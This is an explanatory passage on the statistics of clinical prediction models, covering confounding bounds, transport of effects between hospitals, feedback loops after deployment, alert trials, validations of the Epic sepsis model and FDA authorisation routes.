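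*Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) replaces the assumption of no confounding with a limit, Λ, on how strong the confounding can be. Its intervals keep their coverage if the true confounding stays within that limit, apart from errors in estimating the treatment probabilities. A person's Γ-value is the smallest Λ at which their interval includes zero. In data on a programme to change students' attitudes to learning, 20% of students had a Γ-value above 1.05 and 7.2% had one above 2.

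Even if confounding was no stronger than 2, the guarantee only limits wrong claims of benefit to 10% of all students. Benefit was claimed for only 7.2%, so every one of these claims could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The coverage is marginal, as it is for ordinary prediction sets, so it provides little assurance about a small group chosen because its results look impressive. Jin and colleagues leave claims about such selected groups to a separate paper.

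### What survives a move to hospital B?

The no-assumption bounds are valid at any hospital. To compute them, hospital B only has to count its own treated and untreated patients and the deaths in each group. But it can't use hospital A's results, so it must wait for its own outcomes, and the resulting range will again be 100 percentage points wide and include zero.

To use A's narrower results, hospital B has to assume something about how the effect itself travels. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which determines when an effect measured in one population can be calculated for another, given a diagram of how the two differ. In the simplest case, the effect among patients with the same characteristics x is the same in both places, and only the mix of patients changes. Then

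average effect at B = sum over x of (effect at A for patients with x) × (share of B's patients with x).

A drug's average effect can differ between two hospitals even if it affects similar patients in the same way at both. Suppose a trial at hospital A finds that a drug lowers mortality by 6 percentage points in patients with high lactate and raises it by 2 points in everyone else. A quarter of A's patients have high lactate, so the average effect there is zero. If half of hospital B's patients have high lactate, the drug lowers mortality there by 2 points on average.

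In this example, lactate is an effect modifier, which means that the size of the effect depends on it. Hussain and colleagues say this kind of transport requires the relevant effect modifiers to be recorded in both populations, unless their mix is the same or the effect doesn't vary within the groups compared. Records can fail to meet this requirement simply because values are missing, as with lactate in the Boston records described earlier. Hospital A must also have treated the kinds of patient that B admits, and the treatment must be the same in practice. The same catheter may have a different effect when a more experienced team uses it, even in identical patients.

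The same weighted sum works for bounds. If confounding at hospital A leaves a range of −12 to 0 points for patients with high lactate and −1 to +5 for the rest, the range for B is −6.5 to +2.5. This calculation uses A's value of Λ because the confounding occurred in A's records. Calculating the range from B's own records would require a Λ that holds at B.

A's value may be too low for that, even if doctors at both hospitals make decisions in the same way. Any characteristic that A records and B does not becomes an unrecorded factor at B. In the catheter records, hiding one typical characteristic changed some patients' odds of treatment by a factor of 1.63, which is more than enough to explain away the result. An instrument that works well at A may also work poorly at B. The senior doctor's rota, for example, might be a poor instrument at B if the most experienced nurses there work the same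 weeks as the senior doctor.

An effect that appears in a second set of patient records can still be due to chance or an unrecorded factor. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* compared ways of stepping up drugs that raise blood pressure. Among Boston patients on low doses, mortality was about 11 to 12 percentage points lower under one strategy than under another, and the difference was in the same direction in the eICU records. An unrecorded factor would need to be associated with both epinephrine use and death by a risk ratio of about 2.2 to fully explain the Boston estimate. The corresponding figure for the confidence limit nearest to no effect was 1.00, so sampling error alone could account for the result.

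Agreement between the databases makes it less likely that the result is due to chance or a quirk of one hospital. It does much less to rule out confounding, because doctors in different hospitals learn from the same textbooks and may withhold a drug from the same kinds of patients for the same unrecorded reasons. Several observational studies linked hormone replacement therapy to a lower risk of cardiovascular disease, but randomised trials later found that it raised the risk.

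## What happens to a guarantee once clinicians act on the predictions?

A hospital usually installs a prediction model so that doctors will treat some patients differently. If they do, some of the outcomes covered by the guarantee change. The calibration patients received the old care, so they are no longer exchangeable with patients whose doctors see the predictions. The model has caused concept shift, meaning that patients with the same blood tests now have different outcomes than before.

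### A sepsis alert that saves lives and looks less accurate

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 ward patients a year with suspected sepsis, and 100 of them die. A model gives 200 patients a 45% risk of death and the other 800 a risk of 1.25%. These risks match the death rates under usual care, where 90 patients in the first group die and 10 in the second. Only the prediction sets of the 200 high-risk patients include "dies", so the sets cover 90% of deaths.

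The hospital then turns on an alert for the 200 high-risk patients. Doctors give them antibiotics sooner, which prevents a third of their deaths.

| | Before the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 high-risk patients | 90 | 60 |
| Deaths among the other 800 | 10 | 10 |
| Observed risk in the high-risk group (predicted: 45%) | 45% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Coverage among patients who die | 90% | 86% |

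Probability calibration, discrimination and coverage among deaths all get worse, even though thirty fewer patients die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, and points out that the models whose alerts lead to the most successful treatment may end up the least accurate.

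A hospital that monitors accuracy could undo the benefit by recalibrating the model on the new outcomes. The predicted risk of the high-risk group would fall to 30%. If doctors give early antibiotics only above 40%, they would stop giving them to this group, and its mortality would return to 45%. Re-certification would also go wrong, because to cover 90% of the 70 remaining deaths, the sets would have to cover some deaths in the low-risk group. Those 800 patients all have the same predicted risk, so all their sets would have to include "dies", although nothing about them or their care has changed.

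Reweighting for covariate shift does not help, because the mix of patients has not changed. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run coverage even when the prediction sets influence the outcomes, but if a set contained only "dies" and treatment then saved the patient, the method would count that prediction as an error.

Performative prediction is the general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. Later economists showed that a prediction can equal the outcome it causes, provided the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. A treatment cutoff breaks this condition. If the cutoff is 40%, a prediction of 45% leads to treatment and turns out too high, while a prediction of 30% leads to no treatment and turns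 out too low. No other number is right either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for models that work well on the data their own deployment produces. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, but they are not always desirable. For example, hospital A could give its high-risk patients a prediction just above 40% a third of the time and just below 40% otherwise. About 40% of them would then die, as predicted, but only 30% would die if doctors treated them all.

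### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model predicts 9% for a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After being retrained on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out.

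Some of the patients who died without ECMO might have died even with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The records look the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot learn from them which patients it should have treated.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats exactly the wrong patients.

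As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, the figures are 60% and 20%. The new policy causes 20 extra deaths, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

The theorem assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that they now use the model to split patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no characteristic and treat only one group. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUROC cannot fall. Using the model is harmful if a group loses a treatment that helps it or starts receiving one that harms it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so even excellent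 external validation does not rule out harm.

Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUROC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. Whether that is good depends on which group changed:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
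| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the sepsis alert in the last. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They recommend using the table only to judge models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation. The table could easily mislead if other treatments changed at the same time, and the proofs do not cover models with many inputs.

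A second theorem concerns probability calibration. For patients with characteristics x,

change in risk = (change in the probability of treatment) × (effect of treatment on risk).

If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the left side is zero for every x, so either treatment did not change or it changed only where it has no effect on the outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which seems slightly too strong. If the cancer centre had withheld radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. A model with many inputs could also stay calibrated if its use helped some patients and equally harmed others with the same predicted risk.

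Both papers suggest predicting a patient's risk under a specified treatment. A model that predicted a 45% risk for the high-risk sepsis patients without early antibiotics and a 30% risk with early antibiotics would stay accurate however many of those patients doctors treated. But building such a model requires either large randomised trials or the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

### Trials of deployed models and alerts

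Randomising the use of a deployed model allows its effect to be measured directly, but many evaluations are not randomised. In July 2026, researchers reported on a system at RWJBarnabas Health in which a machine-learning score, the Epic Deterioration Index, automatically triggers a call to the rapid response team. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18% reduction in mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) more cautiously describes the result as an association.

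The evidence on mortality supports that caution. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a sepsis system with an 18.7% relative reduction in mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours, compared with patients whose staff responded later. But staff may respond faster on better-staffed shifts or when a patient is obviously infected. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a before-and-after study in which mortality fell, but a comparison with a control group could not rule out that the intervention had no effect. Among the randomised studies of sepsis models in the same review, one reported lower mortality and another no material effect.

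The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, provides stronger evidence. Its model estimates the risk of deterioration from the content and timing of nurses' notes and shows staff a green, yellow or red label. The trial randomised groups of patients, not individuals, and covered 60,893 hospital stays. According to Peter Liu's summary on JournalFeed, the death rate among patients in hospital was 36% lower with the model (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), and stays were about a tenth shorter. The benefit is large but may depend on how nurses at those hospitals write their notes. Pike's finding that measurement patterns from one hospital added no clear benefit elsewhere is a reason to test the model again before relying on it at another hospital.

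The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The alert used qSOFA, a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, rather than a learned model. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, all wards began with the alert running but hidden, and every two months five more wards, in random order, began to see it. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports 29,442 patients in the screening group and 30,613 in the comparison group. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with screening, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). Patients in the screening group came from later months on average, so the analysis had to separate the alert's effect from other changes over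 time. That was unusually hard because some wards took COVID-19 patients during the trial.

A stepped-wedge trial of a learned model that predicts cardiac arrest is planned in South Korean hospitals. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), was published in October and contains no results.

### An alert with opposite results at different hospitals

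*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest warning about differences between hospitals. The trial randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to a pop-up alert or usual care. The alert followed a fixed rule and appeared if creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week. The trial shows how an alert can affect care, but it did not test a learned model.

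Overall, the alert made no clear difference. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group. Deaths within 14 days were also equally common overall, but not within each type of hospital:

| Hospitals | Deaths with the alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
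| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | About 1 |

At the usual-care death rate, about 32 of the 379 patients in the alert group at the non-teaching hospitals would have died, about 27 fewer than did. Adjusting for differences between the groups lowers the relative risk to 1.58, or about 22 excess deaths.

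Chance could explain some of this. Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the six hospitals but chose the split into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, so the P value of 0.001 for the difference between the two types is weaker evidence than it looks. The test across all six hospitals gave P = 0.05. However, the death rate at the non-teaching hospitals in the two years before the trial was also 8.6%, so the rate in the usual-care group was not unusually low. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating. They could not explain it by extra intravenous fluids, drugs or the number of other alerts.

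Randomised trials of kidney injury alerts have also shown less benefit than other studies. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm in some settings. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality, although kidney injury progressed less often with alerts.

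### What a trial guarantees

A randomised trial estimates the average effect of a model as staff used it in the trial's hospitals at the time, with a confidence interval. For the kidney alert, the 95% interval runs from 1.4 fewer to 2.7 more patients per 100 with worsening injury, dialysis or death. The estimate does not require the model to be calibrated. Because patients were randomly assigned to the alert, it also does not require the assumptions about unmeasured confounding that are used to bound effects from ordinary records.

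This is much closer to what patients care about than coverage is. But the guarantee is an average, so there could still be harm at one of the trial's hospitals. It also provides little evidence about hospital B if staff there respond to alerts differently, or about hospital A after a software update.

### Randomising the roll-out at each hospital

Hospital B could instead randomise the alert among its own patients, showing it for half and hiding it for the rest. In the sepsis example, if 45% of high-risk patients died with hidden alerts and 30% with visible ones, the hospital would know that the model was still calibrated for usual care and that acting on it saved lives. If the hospital measured accuracy only on patients with visible alerts, it couldn't tell whether acting on the alerts had saved lives or the model had overestimated risk.

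The software can cost little, because the record system can enrol and randomise patients automatically, as it did for Wilson and colleagues. The main difficulty is the number of patients. In a unit with 1,000 admissions a year and 5% mortality, a trial needs about 13,500 patients, or more than 13 years, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality to 4%. It needs only about 1,200 patients, or 15 months, to detect a rise as large as the one at the non-teaching hospitals. A local roll-out can therefore detect a large rise in mortality, but its results have to be combined with those from other hospitals to show a modest benefit or rule out a modest harm.

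Even large trials can miss harm at individual hospitals if nobody looks for it. The kidney trial's safety board reviewed the results four times but did not analyze them separately by hospital.

Staff may also learn from the alerts they see and change how they treat patients whose alerts are hidden, which makes the alert's effect look smaller. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, and a small hospital may have only one suitable ward. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

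Consent is another difficulty. The kidney trial did not ask patients for consent because the alert seemed to pose minimal risk, but Wilson and colleagues say that assumption proved wrong. Continuing to hide an alert that works also causes avoidable deaths. In the sepsis example, hiding it for a tenth of the high-risk patients, to keep a check on the model, would cause about three more deaths a year.

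## Does good performance at several hospitals predict performance at the next?

Hospital B is unlikely to have run its own trial before installing a model, so its managers usually rely on external validations from other hospitals. Each validation measures performance at one hospital, over one period and with that hospital's way of recording data. Even a million patients from that hospital would not show how much performance varies between hospitals.

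A model can also score higher at a new hospital and still do worse than a model trained there. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained a sepsis model on the multi-hospital eICU records and applied it to intensive care patients in Boston. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.749 to 0.769, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824, so Boston's patients were easier to rank. In the 2025 review of intensive care models described earlier, Rockenschaub and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the external validations and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

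### A range for the next hospital

Suppose researchers validate a model on many patients at each of ten hospitals. The mean AUROC is 0.75, and the hospitals' true AUROCs have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.04. The mean has a standard error (SE) of 0.04/√10, or about 0.013, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.78.

That interval describes the average hospital, and B may not be average. A random-effects meta-analysis treats each hospital's true AUROC as a draw from a normal distribution. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give the usual approximate prediction interval for one more draw:

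mean ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of hospitals minus two. For ten hospitals and a 95% interval, t is 2.31, so the interval is 0.75 ± 0.10, or about 0.65 to 0.85. A model might be worth using for alerts at an AUROC of 0.85, but probably not at 0.65.

With 100 hospitals and the same τ, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.74–0.76, but the prediction interval would still be 0.67–0.83, because studying more hospitals doesn't reduce the differences between them. With only three hospitals, t is 12.7 and the prediction interval runs from 0.16 to above 1, the maximum possible AUROC. Snell and colleagues recommend calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, log(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), which avoids impossible values and made the distribution closer to normal in their simulations.

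The formula assumes that B comes from the same population of hospitals as the ten. The conformal methods that treat hospitals as the sampled units need a similar assumption, though they don't need normality. Even if the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over repeated meta-analyses. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) shows that with few studies, most intervals cover nearly all new settings while others cover far fewer than 95%.

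Intervals for calibration can be much wider. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries, that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19. The 95% prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for its AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths. At the next hospital, the model could therefore predict anywhere from about half to about four times as many deaths as occur.

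### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, reports an independent test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, with an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model identified a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Part of the gap between these results and Epic's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was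 not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

A later study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the 2023 study's researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, which was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined these results with two from Michigan and estimated a mean AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

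The formula above gives a 95% prediction interval of about 0.49 to 0.78 when applied to the same eleven results on the log-odds scale. Results from elsewhere have fallen outside it at both ends. Tuttle and colleagues cite external validations ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, and a 2026 study of four health systems found 0.65 to 0.84 for the same model. Results should occasionally fall outside a 95% interval, but this one is also based on a narrow sample, since nine of the results come from one hospital network and the other two from one university.

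Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression with an ensemble of decision trees and lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

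| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Median stay | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.9 days | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 1.25 days | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures were about right. But the thresholds don't transfer between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases. All four systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so the study can't show how well it works as delivered. The AUROCs also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis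 cases.

These four results give a prediction interval of 0.48 to 0.98, which is almost useless. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth health system, Mass General Brigham, with an AUROC of 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis. That narrows the interval to 0.67 to 0.96. The two studies include more than 425,000 encounters, but the sample size for predicting performance at the next health system is only five.

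### Which hospitals had worse results?

Hospital B could make a more specific forecast if it knew which hospital characteristics lower a model's performance. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

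The link between sepsis rates and AUROC depends heavily on two hospitals, where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, sepsis rates ranged from 4% to 8% and were weakly related to AUROC. For example, a hospital with a 6.5% rate had an AUROC of 0.60, while one with 8.2% had 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of several features that tend to occur together.

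The revised model also did worse at Michigan and Oregon, the two systems that each consisted only of a large referral hospital. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a long stay.

Results may differ between hospitals partly because studies count different patients. At Mass General Brigham, two thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. A model can easily rank these patients below those with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The very short median stays at Emory and MetroHealth suggest that many of their patients were also easy to rank.

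The definition of the outcome can affect measured performance as much as the hospital does. Dutta and colleagues tested the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range is nearly as wide as the range across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

### Does training on more hospitals help?

In an early study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) found that a model trained across many eICU hospitals performed well at others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data.

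Rockenschaub and colleagues' 2023 study was a harder test, with 334,812 intensive care stays from four sources: one Dutch, one Swiss, the Boston records and eICU. A model trained on the Dutch records to predict kidney injury had an AUROC 0.21 lower on eICU than on the Dutch records. Models trained on three sources usually performed about as well on the fourth as the best single-source model. For predicting death, these pooled models had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for models trained and tested on the same source. The pooled models also often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would have to recalibrate them.

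The researchers also tried five training methods designed to find patterns that hold across hospitals. None consistently outperformed ordinary training on the pooled data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss records from 0.68 to 0.75, but lowered it in eICU from 0.80 to 0.66. A hospital without outcome data of its own could not have known which result to expect. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) reports more frequent gains from another method, especially at the most unusual hospitals, though not in every setting.

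Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that the eICU results were good because the database covers so many hospitals that nearly every test hospital resembles at least one training hospital. If so, the benefit comes from variety, and adding more hospitals of the same type would do little. Pike calls for studies that separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more patients, at least for models that learn from how often staff take measurements.

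Data from a variety of hospitals may not help if the outcome depends on local decisions. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models, built from many institutions' records, did very well on separate data from many institutions but much worse at one new hospital. Models built at that hospital with the same method did well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local rules, which a model can't learn from other hospitals' records.

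### How often do researchers validate models elsewhere?

Most clinical prediction models are never externally validated. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, found 4,354 abstracts about such models from 2025. Of these, 13.9% described an external validation, the highest share since their data began in 2001. That figure may be too high because the count relied on keywords. When they read 90 papers counted this way from 2021 in full, 19% only mentioned external validation as future work.

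The share of models that have been externally validated varies by field. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* found external validation for 12 of 103 models concerning diabetes in pregnancy. Nine of the 12 were tested on later patients from the same centre, and no independent team had tested any of them. For survival in advanced cancer, *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* reports a share of 46%, but a few models account for most of the studies, including one with 16 validations in 10 countries.

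Existing studies often use the same hospitals. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' 2025 review, 83% of the externally validated intensive care models used the Boston records, eICU or both. A prediction interval based on these studies would be of very little use to a hospital in rural India.

### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "externally valid", because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They describe a program for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, other patient characteristics and hospital factors such as the scanner model, so the program had probably relied on differences in these factors. Models of kidney injury at American veterans' hospitals drifted in the same way as EuroSCORE,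 increasingly overestimating the risk between 2003 and 2012.

They also question journals' demands that every new model be externally validated, because researchers may then report only one favourable setting. They recommend testing models in many settings, measuring how much performance varies, and validating models locally before use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further and propose replacing external validation with local validation that each hospital repeats over time.

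Whether a hospital can do this depends largely on how common the outcome is. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, so it could collect 100 in about nine days. An intensive care unit with 50 deaths a year, like hospital A's, would need two years.

Smaller samples are still informative. If the AUROC at such a unit is 0.75, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.81 after 100 deaths. After 34 deaths, or about eight months, the interval is as narrow as the 0.65 to 0.85 interval from ten other hospitals. The local result also doesn't depend on whether those hospitals resemble B. External validation remains useful for ruling out poor models before B starts a test that takes months, and for hospitals too small to run such a test.

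The first local validation is easiest to interpret if staff can't see the predictions. Mass General Brigham ran the revised Epic model this way for more than five months before deciding whether to use it. Later checks are harder to interpret, because alerts can change both what happens to patients and what gets recorded. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Under that definition, an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and give antibiotics can turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis and make the model look more accurate than it is.

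## What does a regulator's authorisation certify?

Hospital B's managers may prefer a model that a regulator has already authorised. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, for a stated intended use, which specifies what the device does and for which patients. If the FDA has authorised a program to find diabetic eye disease in adults, that authorisation does not certify how well the program works in children.

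### Three routes to the American market

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must leave the new device as safe and effective as the predicate. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* points out that substantial equivalence does not mean the device improves patients' outcomes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the route doesn't require prospective testing on people either.

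Equivalence to a predicate device is only as meaningful as the evidence for that predicate, and small losses in performance can add up. If each new device could be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the fifth device after the original could be 10 points less sensitive than the original.

The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA creates a category for the device and sets "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of that kind. Later manufacturers can use the first device as a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and their manufacturers must show a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials rather than a predicate. De Novo devices must meet the same standard with the help of their special controls, but no law defines "reasonable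 assurance" as a probability.

### Prediction models outside the device rules

Some prediction models need no authorisation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The first, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises it, rules out software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. The software must also work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision without dictating it, and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation.

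The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, by the law firm Katten, suggests that software that issues time-critical directives or hides its logic is still likely to face device oversight.

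The rules would therefore probably exempt a point score that a doctor can add up on paper. They would probably cover a neural network that warns of deterioration within hours, because the doctor can't follow how the network produces its warning and has little time to try. None of the four criteria concerns accuracy, so a transparent score that is badly calibrated for hospital B's patients could still be exempt. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the original Epic sepsis model, which had no FDA authorisation.

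### The IDx-DR trial as a quantitative guarantee

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose without a clinician also reading the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and reports whether a patient has more than a mild form.

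Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind the decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images, and a specialist reading centre graded these without seeing IDx-DR's results. Of the 819 patients whom the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The main analysis adjusted these figures slightly:

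| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| True value assumed when planning the trial's size | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

Accounts of the trial often treat the second row as the bar that IDx-DR had to beat. The paper's abstract compares the results with 85% and 82.5%, and the FDA's own summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls these figures performance thresholds. But the statistical methods make 75% and 77.5% the null hypotheses, the values that the trial had to reject. The higher figures were the alternative hypotheses, which determine how many patients a trial needs. The usual formula for this is

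n = (1.96·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z·√(p₁(1−p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the value to rule out, p₁ is the assumed true value, and z is 1.04 for an 85% chance of success. With p₀ = 75% and p₁ = 85%, n is 149, the number of patients with retinopathy that the trial planned for.

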